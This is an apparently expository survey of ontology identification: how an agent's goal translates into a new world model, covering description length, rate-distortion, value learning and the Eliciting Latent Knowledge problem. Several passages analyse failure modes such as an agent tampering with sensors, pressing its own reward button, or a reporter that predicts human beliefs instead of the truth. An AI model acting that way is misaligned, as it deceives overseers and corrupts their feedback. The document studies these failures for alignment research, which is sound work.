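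Mollica explains the link with a code in which a meaning of probability p takes −log2 p bits. But in this code a patternless category takes as many bits as an equally common neat one, so simplicity plays no part. Mollica adds that the choice of description language has little effect on the efficiency of a whole vocabulary, but can decide which concept a learner prefers before seeing any data.

### Rate and distortion for a single object

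Shannon's theory needs a probability for every possible input. De Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, call this source distribution "elusive". For an agent, it's available for the states within M1 but not for M1 itself, which is a single object. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, replace the average rate with the complexity of one approximation. For a string x, they define

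r_x(δ) = min { C(y) : d(x,y) ≤ δ },

where C is plain Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length of the shortest program for any y that is within distortion δ of x. (If y is a finite set that contains x, and the distortion is the logarithm of its size, we get Kolmogorov's structure function with the axes exchanged.)

Averaged over a suitable random source, these individual curves come close to Shannon's, but single curves vary as widely as structure functions do. Suppose distortion is the fraction of wrong bits. For a typical random string of a million bits, an approximation with a third of its bits wrong takes about 82,000 bits to describe, and one with a sixth wrong takes about 350,000. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that for some other strings about 82,000 bits are enough for either, so allowing a third of the bits to be wrong instead of a sixth doubles the errors and barely shortens the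 description.

They also prove that the simplest approximation at a given distortion is nearly the best-fitting one, in the sense that what it leaves out looks like random noise. In one experiment, they added noise to a picture of a cross and used an ordinary compressor in place of C. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits. The best approximation of about 250 bits differed from the clean cross in only three pixels, and longer approximations began to reproduce the noise.

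A map that is allowed to lose detail can discard a rare harmful state as if it were noise. We can write the machine's states as a string of 1,024 bits, with a 1 for the harmful state and a 0 for each of the others. Specifying the position of the 1 takes about ten bits. If we allow even one wrong bit, the simplest approximation is all zeros, which describes a machine that is always safe.

### Choosing what the coarse model must predict

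Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, argue that we should choose a coarse description according to what we want to use it for. A scientist first specifies the fine-grained dynamics, an observable to predict, a measure of error, and how much each future time matters. The scientist then looks for a set of coarse states and three maps. One map turns the initial fine state into a coarse state, another moves the coarse state forward in time, and the last turns it into a prediction of the observable. The best choice minimises

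κ × computation cost + α × accuracy cost.

The accuracy cost is the average error over starting states and future times, though it can also use the worst case over starting states. The computation cost includes finding the initial coarse state, running the coarse model and making the predictions.

One of their examples is a flock of birds. The full state has six numbers per bird, three for position and three for velocity. If we only want to predict the flock's centre of mass, fifteen numbers might be enough: the centre of mass, the total momentum and nine numbers for the flock's rough shape. With 1,000 birds, these would replace 6,000 numbers.

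Wolpert and colleagues criticise earlier work that accepted a coarse description whenever its states evolved by their own rules, without further input from the fine model. Pure noise passes this test, and so does a constant, much as the "burnt out" map for the lamp passed a one-sided test. Requiring accurate predictions of an observable rules out such maps if the observable varies in a predictable way.

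When there is no obvious measure of error, Wolpert and colleagues suggest using the mutual information between the predicted and actual observable. They warn that mutual information ignores how the predictions are labeled. Suppose a system stays in one of two states forever, while its coarse model switches between two states at every step. The mutual information is at its maximum at every moment, but no fixed rule turns the coarse state into a correct prediction. They fix this by averaging the joint probabilities over time before computing the mutual information. Even then, a map whose predictions are always reversed scores as well as a correct one.

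The coarse states that predict best may also leave out the old concepts. In another of their examples, the observable is an economy's total output, and they suggest that the best description might combine the states of people in several firms. If the agent's goal concerned one firm, the coarse model might then contain nothing that corresponds to that firm.

To avoid this by making the old state the observable, we would already need the map φ that we are looking for, because the method requires the probability of each value of the observable given the fine state, and for old states those probabilities are φ.

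### Errors after interventions

Because an agent acts on the world as well as predicting it, some recent work measures distortion by how well a map preserves the effects of actions. In *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024), Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen compress variables while preserving causal control over a chosen target. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) defines the error of a map between two causal models by comparing the results of interventions in each and combining the differences over interventions and environments.

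Taking the largest error over all interventions could help with the machine, because an intervention that puts it in the harmful state then counts as much as any other, even though it enters that state by chance only once in 1,024 steps. If we take an average instead, the error can again be negligible. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) proves a lower bound on the average distortion of any abstraction with a given number of parts, but we can learn little about one rare state from an average. All these measures also require a target or a coarse model for comparison, so we would need to know which intervention on M1 corresponds to making the machine "harmful".

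### Distortion measured in value

A more direct solution is to measure distortion by its effect on the agent's goal. Suppose we already know that the harmful state has utility −1,000 and the others have utility 0. The distortion is then the difference between a state's utility and the utility we assign to its label. Without a flag, the average distortion is 1,000/1,024, or about 0.98, so the flag is worth its 0.011 bits for any β above about 0.0114. Keeping the light doesn't reduce the distortion, so the best map now drops the light and keeps the flag.

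Averaging can still hide a smaller harm. If the harmful state has utility −1, the average distortion without the flag is about 0.001, and with β = 10 the best map drops the flag again. Smoothing the utility over similar states would carry the same risk. If we use the largest distortion over all states instead of the average, the rarity of the harmful state doesn't matter.

*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) uses a worst case of this kind for agents that can't learn every detail of their environment. The environment is made of many separate tasks, and the reward for the n-th task is at most 1/n. An agent that tries to learn all of them wastes time on tasks that hardly affect its total reward.

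The rate-distortion version compares two models by their Bellman updates. For a policy π and a function V that assigns a value to each state, the update at state s is the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of V at the next state. The distortion is the largest squared difference between the two models' updates, over all states and over chosen sets of policies and value functions.

The agent starts each episode with a probability for each possible model. It finds the compression that keeps the fewest bits about the true model with an expected distortion of at most D. It then draws a model from its beliefs, compresses it, and follows the best policy for the compressed model. Over N episodes of T steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the compression adds at most 2NT√D to the expected loss of reward. For 1,000 episodes of ten steps and D = 0.0001, that is at most 200 out of a possible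 10,000. The rest of the loss comes from learning the compressed model. The paper's bound on this part assumes a limit on the reward lost per bit learned, and the paper leaves that limit to future work.

The worst case here is over states, but the agent still averages over its beliefs. If the agent assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to a harmful state that would change one reward by 1, and nothing else differs, ignoring that state adds only 0.001 to the expected distortion.

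In *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, Rosas (2026) applies the idea to states and actions within a single model. The distortion between two state-action pairs is the difference in their rewards plus a discounted distance between their next states. In three small test worlds, the resulting maps allowed optimal behaviour while keeping the equivalent of 13% to 32% of the state-action pairs. Exact methods that preserved all values and could also match different actions kept 20% to 95%. Rosas also bounds the error in the agent's estimated values by its worst-case learning and abstraction errors, divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an abstraction error of 0.1 could add as much as 10 to the error in those values. However, the maps minimise average distortion, which can bound the worst case only under further conditions.

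In both methods, the reward is part of the fine model, so the agent can learn it or look it up. But an agent translating an old goal has a utility function only on the states of M0. To find the utility of a fine state, it already needs the map that the distortion was supposed to help it choose.

### Using the old utility with a margin of caution

If the agent measures distortion by U(φ(s)), the translated utility under a provisional map φ, it will find no distortion whichever map it starts with, because the states φ merges always have equal translated utility. Even a map that sends all 1,024 states of the machine to "safe" causes no distortion by this measure.

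To be cautious, we could assume that each translated utility might be wrong by up to m. If m is much smaller than a harm of 1,000, the provisional map can still hide that harm. If m is 1,000, any state might be the harmful one, so the agent can't safely merge any of them, and its labels take ten bits per step instead of 0.011.

Arumugam and Van Roy prove that enlarging the set of policies or value functions that a compressed model must work for never reduces the number of bits needed. They also cite a proof that, if the set includes all policies and all value functions, only the true model passes the test exactly. Rosas gives a cautious distortion for the case where we know only that values lie between −C and C. It avoids assumptions about which next states are similar, but it still uses the rewards of the fine states.

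The agent could instead make a list of plausible maps, such as all those whose total description length is within a few bits of the shortest, and merge two states only if every map on the list gives them the same utility. Suppose each of k maps picks out a different state of the machine as the harmful one. The agent then needs a separate label for each of those k states and one more for the rest, if any:

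| Suspected states | Bits per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 |
| 16 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 5.5 |
| 1,024 | 10 |

A short list therefore needs few bits, and the agent doesn't have to know which map is right before deciding what to keep. But the intended map must be on the list, and the coding language affects which maps come within a few bits of the shortest.

Keeping the right distinctions also doesn't tell the agent which states are good. The agent could give each state the lowest utility that any map on the list assigns to it. It would then avoid all 16 suspected states, including the 15 harmless ones. But if the list for the lamp contains both the natural map and its reversal, each state counts as "off" under one of them, so its lowest utility is 0. The agent then has no more reason to press the button than it would with the constant map.

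## The shortest map and the shortest translated utility function

An agent needs the map φ only to turn its old utility function, U, into a translated one, U'. It could skip the map and look for the shortest U' directly. The result can differ from the U' that the shortest map produces, because φ has to assign an old state to every new state, while U may depend on only a few of the differences between old states.

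### How the two lengths are related

We can compute U' by running a program for φ and then a program for U, so

K(U') ≤ K(U) + K(φ) + c,

where c is a constant.

K(U') may be far below this limit. Suppose M0 describes a warehouse with a door and 1,000 numbered crates, and the agent's goal is to keep the door shut. M1 renumbers the crates in no pattern. A full description of the correct φ has to match every new number to an old one, which takes log2(1000!), or about 8,530 bits. U' only has to check the door, which might take 50 bits.

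The inequality also gives a lower bound on the map's length. If the old goal takes 100 bits to describe and every acceptable translation of it takes at least 500, then every acceptable map takes at least about 400.

Looking for U' directly saves little if U gives every old state a different utility, because anyone who has M0, U and U' can then reconstruct the map by reading φ(s) off the value of U'(s). For example, if an agent wants the coin in the sealed box to show heads, U' sorts the 1,000 microscopic states into the same two groups as φ does.

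In the corridor, U depends only on whether the agent is on old square 4, so the 1,024 maps from the five new squares to the four old ones give only 32 different translated utility functions. Of these maps, 81 assign utility 1 only to new square 5, including both inner merges but only one of the end merges. The choice between the tied end merges therefore affects the goal, but the choice between the tied inner merges does not.

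### Why the shortest function needs a constraint

We can code a goal in the new corridor by stating how many of the five squares have utility 1, and then which ones:

| Squares with utility 1 | Bits |
|---|---|
| None, or all five | 2.58 |
| One, or four | 4.91 |
| Two, or three | 5.91 |

This code breaks the tie between the end merges by one bit, in favour of square 5 alone. But a constant function is shorter, and no more useful to the agent than the constant map. Even if constant functions are excluded, a goal at the left-hand end takes as many bits as one at the right-hand end, so the constraint has to contain some information about the old goal.

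De Blanc ends his paper by suggesting that the designers use a single model and give utilities to only some of its states, leaving the agent to generalise to the rest. Suppose they give square 1 utility 0 and square 5 utility 1. The two shortest functions that fit are both 4.91 bits long. The first gives utility 1 only to square 5, and the second gives it to every square except square 1. If the designers also give square 3 utility 0, the second function no longer fits, and the first becomes the only shortest function.

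The numbers in a utility function are partly arbitrary. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe utility functions as a notation for preferences, and point out that multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the preferences unchanged. Utilities of 0 and 1 lead to the same choices as utilities of 3.7 and 912.4, but take fewer bits to write. Minimising K(U') picks the shortest version, unless the constraint fixes the numbers.

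### When the new model is finer

Composing U with φ can also give a utility function that the designers wouldn't have chosen. Suppose M0 describes a line with ten positions, 0 to 9, and the agent wants to get as far along it as possible, so U(x) = x. The agent then discovers that the line has 100 positions, 0 to 99. The obvious map is φ(x) = floor(x/10), which divides by ten and rounds down. Composition gives U'(x) = floor(x/10), so moving from position 10 to position 19 gains nothing, and the next step gains a whole unit. A smooth function such as x/10 seems closer to the original goal.

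One remedy is to start with a prior over utility functions on the new states. The agent picks the most probable function whose average over each block of ten positions equals the old utility of that block. The function x/10 doesn't quite satisfy this condition. Its average over positions 0 to 9 is 0.45 instead of 0, and it is 0.45 too high on every other block as well. The straight line that satisfies the condition is

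U'(x) = x/10 − 0.45.

Subtracting 0.45 everywhere doesn't change the agent's preferences. The subtraction would matter only if the utility function also covered other things, still measured in the old units.

The staircase satisfies the condition too, so the choice between the line and the staircase depends on the prior. If we penalise the squares of the changes in slope, the line has a penalty of 0 and the staircase a penalty of 18. A prior that gives shorter programs more weight may favour the staircase, since floor(x/10) is shorter than x/10 − 0.45 in most programming languages. But if we require the block averages to match the old utilities only up to a change of scale and an added constant, U'(x) = x also qualifies, because its averages are ten times the old utilities plus 4.5, and it is shorter than the staircase.

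Smoothing also helps with the corridor map that merges squares 4 and 5. If the two squares must have an average utility of 1 and the others must have utility 0, minimizing the same penalty on changes in slope gives 0.6 to square 4 and 1.4 to square 5, so the agent now has a reason to take the last step.

Without a good prior, the averaging condition only weakly constrains the utilities of individual positions. A block with an average of 3 could have nine positions with utility 0 and one with utility 30, and the agent would then look for that one position. The condition also gives all ten positions in a block equal weight, though the designers may have been thinking only of the positions they had seen.

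De Blanc's maps can be random, which can smooth U' without a prior over utility functions. If φ sends position 50 to old position 4 or 5 with suitable probabilities, U'(50) is a weighted average of 4 and 5. A random map can produce U'(x) = x/11, which rises steadily from 0 to 9, but not x/10 − 0.45, which runs from −0.45 to 9.45, because an average of numbers between 0 and 9 always lies between 0 and 9. For the same reason, a random map that also satisfies the averaging condition must give every position in the top block a utility of exactly 9. The agent would then have no reason to go beyond position 90.

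A random φ blurs every goal in the same way, whether or not the goal should be smooth. If the ten old positions are the floors of a building and the new ones are the heights of a lift in tenths of a floor, an agent maximizing U'(x) = x would send the lift nine tenths of a floor above the top landing. Here the staircase function is closer to what the designers want. A prior over utility functions could treat the two cases differently only if someone had built the difference into it.

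### Making diamonds

In the examples so far, we could see which translation was sensible. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses the harder problem of specifying an agent with vast computing power that makes as much diamond as possible. The goal has a clear physical definition, since we can measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* imagines that the programmers write this goal in a model made of atoms, and that the agent then discovers nuclear physics. The natural translation counts a nucleus with six protons as a carbon atom. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes what may happen if the agent has no translation. The old utility function finds no carbon atoms in the new model, so every outcome there has the same utility. If the agent gives the old model a small probability p, the expected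 utility of an action a is

p × E[U | a, old model] + (1 − p) × constant.

The constant is the same for every action, so the old model determines what the agent does, however small p is. A constant function can therefore be harmful, because the agent could use up real resources pursuing diamonds in a world that almost certainly doesn't exist.

Even the natural translation leaves open whether carbon-14 should count. It has six protons and eight neutrons, while ordinary carbon-12 has six of each. "Six protons" is shorter than "six protons and six neutrons", so both of our rules would probably count carbon-14. This seems reasonable, because it forms the same chemical bonds, but the old model had no neutrons and the old goal did not distinguish the two. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of how much we should care about it. Few people would decide that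 by choosing the shorter definition. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. If a method learns only from answers to objective questions but also needs an understanding of our values, it is unclear where that understanding would come from. In our case, the preference for short descriptions would decide the question, although nobody had chosen the answer.

### Learning the goal from examples

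Soares suggests keeping the labelled examples from which the agent learned its goal. When the agent finds a better model of whatever caused its observations, it reinterprets the examples in that model and learns the goal again. The examples constrain the direct rule, because the agent can look for the shortest U' that fits them without mapping all the other states. A reader commenting on Arbital's page similarly argues that whatever method first taught the agent a concept should also work under the new physics. On this view, the difficulty comes largely from writing the goal directly into a fixed model.

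But the shortest function that fits the examples may be about the wrong thing. If people show the agent diamonds through a camera, it receives the examples as patterns of pixels. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* points out that an agent that learns a concept about pixels could satisfy its goal by putting a picture in front of the camera. We want the concept to be about a cause of the pixels, but the pixels have many causes. For a picture of a diamond, *Ontology identification* lists the light reflected from the stone, the stone itself, the geological pressures that formed it and the laws of physics.

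Adding examples can make this worse. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a person presses a button on seeing a strawberry on a pedestal, and the presses serve as labels. Suppose the person makes three mistakes in 1,000 examples. If the agent uses the concept "strawberry", it needs about 27 bits to list the exceptions. The concept "the button is pressed" has no exceptions, so it gives a shorter total if it takes less than 27 bits more to describe. With 100,000 examples and the same error rate, the list of exceptions takes about 2,900 bits, so the button concept's advantage grows. An agent that adopted this concept could press the button itself.

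The agent could try to find out which concept the person meant. As Arbital explains, an experiment may not help, because pressing the button always produces a positive label. It is safer to describe the alternatives to the person and ask which one they meant, though the agent then needs a reliable way to identify the person in its new model. Soares adds that the agent must know which questions are worth asking. It might spend weeks asking about wind patterns before asking whether the happy-looking figures in its plans need to have brains.

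Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposes an agent that considers a pool of possible utility functions. It gives each one a probability that depends on what it has observed and done, and chooses actions by their expected utility across the pool. The agent can therefore remain uncertain about a goal and learn more about it. But someone still has to specify a rule for how observations change the probabilities. If a press of the button counts as evidence about strawberries, the rule must account for mistaken presses and for presses that the agent caused.

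### Evidence about the goal

Learning U' directly works best if the goal ignores most of the old model, as in the warehouse, and if people can reliably judge outcomes described in the new one. A map is more useful if the designers have several goals or expect to change them, since the same φ translates any utility function on M0. A map can also use the old model's categories. Aronowitz argues in *Locating values in the space of possibilities* that the states humans think in are part of the basis of what we value, not merely a reflection of it. If this holds for the designers, their choice of states is evidence about the goal, and an agent that keeps only the numbers in U loses some of that evidence.

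The most useful evidence comes from cases where the candidate functions disagree. For the line of 100 positions, we could ask the designers whether position 19 is better than position 10. For the diamonds, we could ask them about carbon-14. They may not have an answer. *Ontological Crises* (2018) describes a scenario that its author doesn't know how they would want to resolve.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when feedback is enough to determine a person's values. In their model, each outcome has a list of features, such as how much diamond it contains. To get the outcome's value, we multiply each feature's strength by how much the person likes that feature, then add up the results. The person bases their feedback on the features they believe are present. If we know those beliefs, we can interpret the feedback as being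 about what the person thought had happened.

Suppose the features are "diamond" and "sparkle", and every example has both or neither. If an example with both gets a score of 1, we know only that the two rewards add up to 1. If the person also scored some sparkling glass that they recognised as glass, we would learn the reward for sparkle and therefore the reward for diamond. But we wouldn't need to know the separate rewards if nothing could have one feature without the other, because each possible outcome would have the same value however we divided the reward, much as the two inner merges give the same goal. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity in the values disappears when the person's beliefs about the examples linearly span all the combinations of features that can occur.

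They also show that a larger set of features can replace the person's exact features if some linear translation turns it into the person's features and agrees with the person's beliefs about every example. Nobody has to find this translation or write it down, so its length doesn't matter, but we still have to describe the person's beliefs about the examples correctly in terms of the larger set.

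## When a map through observations is shorter than the intended one

If an agent can describe what people would believe about an outcome, it can also use those beliefs as a map. For each state of the new model, it predicts what the sensors would show and works out which states of the old model would explain those readings. This map works well as long as the sensors aren't misleading. It can also take fewer bits to describe than the map the designers intended. An agent that adopts it for that reason will care about how things look to people instead of how they are.

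### The intended map and the indirect map

In 2021 Christiano described this problem for an AI that answers people's questions about the world. The people's model is our M0, and the AI's is M1. Each model gives every possible state a probability P, and has a function O that returns the observations the state would produce. (A state here covers a whole stretch of events.) The intended map, c, sends each new state to the old state that describes the same situation. It might group particles into objects, for example, or sort the AI's own categories of plants into "tree" and "not a tree". The indirect map is

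c*(s) = P0(s0 | O0(s0) = O1(s)),

which is a probability distribution over the old states s0. The AI predicts the observations O1(s) and then updates the people's prior on them by Bayes' rule.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of an AI that operates the defences of a vault holding a diamond, while people watch through a camera. M1 distinguishes a vault that contains the diamond from one where a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

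Suppose M0 gives the diamond a 90% chance of being safe, and assumes that a thief fakes the picture in 1% of thefts. When the camera shows a diamond, Bayes' rule makes the probability that it is safe 0.9/(0.9 + 0.001), or about 99.9%. The indirect map therefore sends the faked state to "safe" with probability 99.9%, while the intended map sends it to "stolen". If "safe" has utility 1 and "stolen" has utility 0, two plans compare as follows:

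| Plan | Utility with the intended map | Utility with the indirect map |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond, which works 95% of the time | 0.95 | 0.949 |
| Let the thief take it and fake the picture | 0 | 0.999 |

An agent with the indirect map prefers the fake because it is more reliable than guarding a real diamond.

When the readings carry no information, the indirect map becomes a random version of the constant map. For the lamp in the closed cupboard, it gives every new state the same distribution over "on" and "off". For the coin in the sealed box, it gives each of the 1,000 microscopic states an equal chance of being heads or tails. In de Blanc's corridor, by contrast, the indirect map puts the goal only on the right-hand square, because that square has its own reading.

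### How many bits each map takes

An agent translating its own goal already has M0. If the code for the map can refer to M0, the indirect map needs only instructions to predict the readings with M1 and apply Bayes' rule in M0, which might take a few hundred bits however large the models are. Counting K(φ|M0) instead of K(φ), as we considered earlier, therefore shortens the indirect map too. By the chain rule, the indirect map's total is then within a few hundred bits of the minimum. The intended map's total can't be shorter by more than that, and it is longer if the map contains many bits that neither model supplies.

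The residual can also be shorter with the indirect map. Suppose that in M0 a faked picture has a one-half chance of slipping at each step, while M1 predicts that this thief's picture will stay in place. With the intended map, encoding what the camera shows using M0 takes one extra bit per step. With the indirect map it takes less than a thousandth of a bit, because M0 almost always predicts from the state "safe". Christiano and colleagues make this objection to de Blanc's criterion, whose score is best when a state with tampered sensors maps to the state it looks like.

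If the agent didn't already have M0, the indirect map would have to include it, which would add K(M0|M1) bits. But any exact intended map also takes at least K(M0|M1) bits, up to a constant, because a program could use it to reconstruct M0 from M1. The indirect map would therefore be at most a constant longer than any exact intended map, apart from any bits for the people's prior over starting states.

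### Complexity penalties and large predictors

Real training methods don't search through all programs. In the set-up of Christiano and colleagues, a neural network called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on cases they can judge with confidence. A reporter that uses the intended map (a "direct translator") and one that uses the indirect map (a "human simulator") both answer correctly in all of these cases, so the training data gives no basis for choosing between them.

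At first, a penalty on the reporter's complexity seems to favor the direct translator, which only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. The human simulator has to contain the humans' whole model of the world and a method of inference. The gap should be even wider for a reporter that only answers questions about diamonds, because the direct translator then needs only a few concepts while the human simulator still needs the whole model.

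The human simulator's length depends only on the people's model, whereas the direct translator's can grow with the predictor. If the predictor tracks rigid bodies, the translator needs a fairly simple rule to count the people in a room. The rule is longer if the predictor tracks molecules, longer again for atoms, and longer still for fields. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the penalty favours the human simulator when the predictor is large enough.

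They give a more exact example in Conway's Game of Life. The predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. People explain these counts with a few kinds of object, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The direct translator must store the pattern of cells for each kind of object, and the human simulator must store the rules by which people expect the objects to behave. Suppose the rules take 5,000 bits and there are five patterns, each an n by n square of cells with no regularity. The patterns take 5n² bits, so the direct translator is shorter only when n is at most 31.

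The translator might avoid storing the patterns by searching for them. If the predictor works with quarks, we could describe a diamond as a configuration of quarks that is rare, hard, sparkly and found in the Earth's mantle, and let a program look for one that fits. A few facts may be enough to identify the right one. However, "whatever people would take for a diamond" fits the same facts, so we would have to describe the search so that it excludes the human simulator, and it isn't clear that we can.

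Penalising running time has a better chance of working. The human simulator must infer a whole situation from the video, while the direct translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. This fails if inference in the people's model is easy on the training examples, because the time it takes then stays fixed while the time needed to read the predictor rises with the predictor's size, which might reach 10^13 parts. A time penalty can also reward answering too early. If a robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, a reporter can compute what people will believe before it can compute whether the diamond is gone.

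### Making the intended map pay for itself

The indirect map is shorter still if the AI's model already includes people. Christiano (2021), in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, points out that an AI that predicts people can reuse that ability to predict their answers, but may need new machinery to put its own knowledge into words. Predictable errors in the training answers make the problem worse, as they did with the button and the strawberry.

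Christiano proposed a way to recover the extra bits that the intended map needs. Suppose an AI has a world model of N bits, where N might be a trillion, and a "head" that uses the model to answer questions. An intended head translates the model honestly and takes 10,000 bits, because it must contain the meanings of words. An instrumental head predicts what a person would say and takes 1,000 bits. A simplicity rule therefore selects the instrumental head, because the total is N + 1,000 bits instead of N + 10,000.

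The proposal is to learn both heads and specify the world model in two stages. The first stage specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions. The second fills in the rest, using only completions for which the two heads agree on a set of questions that people answer correctly.

This condition saves bits because it leaves fewer completions to choose from. If four completions out of 1,024 pass the test, naming one of them takes two bits instead of ten. In general, if a fraction f of the completions passes, the condition saves −log2 f bits. The heads agree only if the people in the world model use words the way the intended head does. If a random completion is as unlikely to match this usage as a random head is, f is 2^−10,000 and the condition saves 10,000 bits.

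| Part of the description | Bits |
|---|---|
| Half of the world model | N/2 |
| Both heads | 11,000 |
| The rest of the world model | N/2 |
| Saved by the agreement condition | −10,000 |
| **Total** | **N + 1,000** |

This has the same total description length as the instrumental head alone, and no larger saving is possible. The AI could always make the heads agree by copying the intended head into the other one, so the condition can save at most the number of bits used to specify the intended head.

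To break the tie, Christiano suggested adding some examples that an ordinary labeller gets wrong but a more careful process, perhaps one with extra recordings and help from other AI systems, gets right. Suppose a head that predicts the careful process takes 2,000 bits. The ordinary 1,000-bit head no longer fits all the data, so it can't supply the answers, but it can still be the second head in the agreement test, which uses only the original questions. Pairing it with the intended head still takes N + 1,000 bits, while using the careful head for both purposes takes N + 2,000. The model with the intended head is therefore the shortest by 1,000 bits, provided that agreement between the careful and ordinary heads is common enough among completions to save fewer than 1,000 bits.

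### Why the saving may be smaller when the models differ

The calculation assumed that a random completion and a random head are equally unlikely to use words correctly. Christiano doubted that a similar assumption would hold for the map c between two different world models.

M1 and c together nearly determine M0, the people's model, so M0 takes few further bits once we have stated them. Stating c therefore saves at most the bits that M0 would otherwise take. To use the indirect map, we state M0 directly, and we can shorten its description by assuming that it agrees with M1 in ordinary situations. If c takes 10,000 bits and M0 takes 3,000 under that assumption, stating c saves at most 3,000 bits, so the total description is at least 7,000 bits longer with c than with the indirect map.

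For c to break even, choosing a map at random would have to be as good a way to arrive at the people's model as choosing a simple model that predicts well. But people may have learned their model through something like a search for simple models that predict well, and we have no similar reason to expect a random map to produce it. Christiano wasn't confident in this argument and wanted to check it on specific examples of M0, M1 and c. The argument also doesn't rule out that c is short once we use everything the two models have in common.

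### Other ways to meet the agreement condition

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger (2021) works through the two-head proposal with Christiano, first considering whether it is needed. A world model that includes people must contain a lot about language, which the intended head might reuse. This wouldn't help if the model described people as networks of neurons, because the head couldn't easily get the meanings of words from the neurons. Reuse could also fail if the model described people's reasoning directly, since copying that reasoning with its mistakes may be simpler than correcting it.

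Hubinger then looks for ways to exploit the agreement condition. The AI gets the saving from any condition it can state, not only from agreement between the heads. It could instead require the world model to be logically consistent, or to predict one half of each training example from the other half. Suppose such a condition saves 100,000 bits on its own, and adding the agreement condition brings the saving to 106,000. Agreement then contributes only 6,000 bits, which is less than the 10,000-bit length of the intended head. Some overlap between the two conditions' savings is likely, because a model that predicts written text must already know a lot about language.

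A model can't use the training examples in this way if we test agreement over all possible inputs instead. But people don't understand every possible question, so the test has to exclude questions they couldn't answer. An AI can then meet the condition by filling in people who understand nothing, which Hubinger calls the "rocks for brains" problem. The saving depends on how many completions pass the test, and completions with these people pass even though they wouldn't fit the training data. If one completion in 1,024 contains such people, the condition saves at most ten bits instead of 10,000.

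A less drastic version fills in people who never let a complicated event happen. For instance, if nobody ever chooses to live for a million years, the heads don't have to agree about what such a person would do. Hubinger has a partial remedy that roughly doubles the description length this trick needs. He thinks the "rocks for brains" problem is fatal to the version that tests all inputs, unless we can pick out a large set of basic questions without referring to the people in the model.

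The total also depends on where we divide the world model, and stating the division takes bits. Hubinger suggests using networks that can grow, with a penalty proportional to their size, so that the division wouldn't matter.

### Using the map to describe the new model

Christiano and colleagues try an idea close to the objective L(φ). A direct translator depends on many details of the predictor. It might, for example, report a diamond when the 38th and 187th parts of the predictor's state are equal. If we already know what people believe, we can therefore learn a lot about the predictor from a translator that gives sensible answers. The translator's bits could do "double duty" by also helping to describe the predictor, so that the predictor and the direct translator together take fewer bits than the predictor and the human simulator. In our terms, a longer map would shorten the residual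 by more than the map's extra length.

In practice, they would reward reporters that work with only a few predictors. The human simulator reads only the predicted video, so it works with any predictor that represents video the same way. Each bit of the simulator therefore gives little information about the rest of the predictor.

A human simulator can get round this by memorising the predictor and giving nonsensical answers when paired with any other. Memorising takes many bits if the predictor is complicated, but a predictor can be enormous and still have a short description. A simulation of low-level physics, for example, applies the same few laws to every atom. Suppose the predictor's description takes 2,000 bits, the direct translator's takes 10,000 and the human simulator's takes 5,000. The predictor and the human simulator together take at most about 7,000 bits. The predictor and the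 direct translator together take at least about 10,000, because a description of both can't be much shorter than a description of the translator alone.

A real predictor would also need to specify how the atoms start out, including the ones that make up people, and that could take a great many bits. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the idea work. Both reporters determine how people answer questions, so both shorten that part of the predictor about equally. The direct translator still has to make up for its extra length by shortening the rest of the predictor.

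### Compressing the state and updating the map in steps

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind *Eliciting latent knowledge*, offered prizes for new approaches and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* includes a proposal to compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed state would keep enough information to answer people's questions but too little to reconstruct the video, so the reporter couldn't work out what people would believe.

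The reply is that the compressor can run the human simulator itself and store only people's beliefs about the answers. Suppose 100 vaults all look safe on camera, but thieves have emptied half of them. Storing which are empty takes about 100 bits. If people would be certain that all 100 diamonds are safe, storing their beliefs takes almost no bits. The shortest code therefore copies their mistakes and discards what they don't know. The organisation isn't sure that a compressor could compute this code in a reasonable time, and expects that in practice the best compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

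Another proposal is to train a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and penalise only the change from one reporter to the next. Suppose a direct translator for the first predictor is short, each update to it takes 200 bits, and switching to the human simulator takes 5,000. After 50 updates, the direct translator has gained 10,000 bits, so a penalty on its total length would favour the human simulator. But at every step, updating the translator took far fewer bits than switching, so a penalty on the change favours keeping it. An agent that changes its world model many times could likewise penalise only the change in φ.

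This works only if the models change gradually. A predictor may start to use a completely different method, such as tracking moving patterns in the Game of Life instead of cells, and average the new method's predictions with the old one's. The new method might have little influence at first, but translating it could take 6,000 bits all at once. Keeping the direct translator for the old method and adding a human simulator for the new one takes fewer bits.

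One proposal that doesn't rely on description length is to prefer maps that change little between similar states. Suppose a thief commits a series of robberies, each time raising a fake screen in front of the camera twice as fast as before. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it go up. The intended map changes little between the last two robberies, while the indirect map jumps from "stolen" to "safe". But we would have to measure similarity in M1, and if M1 stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting "not" changes the state only slightly but changes its meaning a lot.

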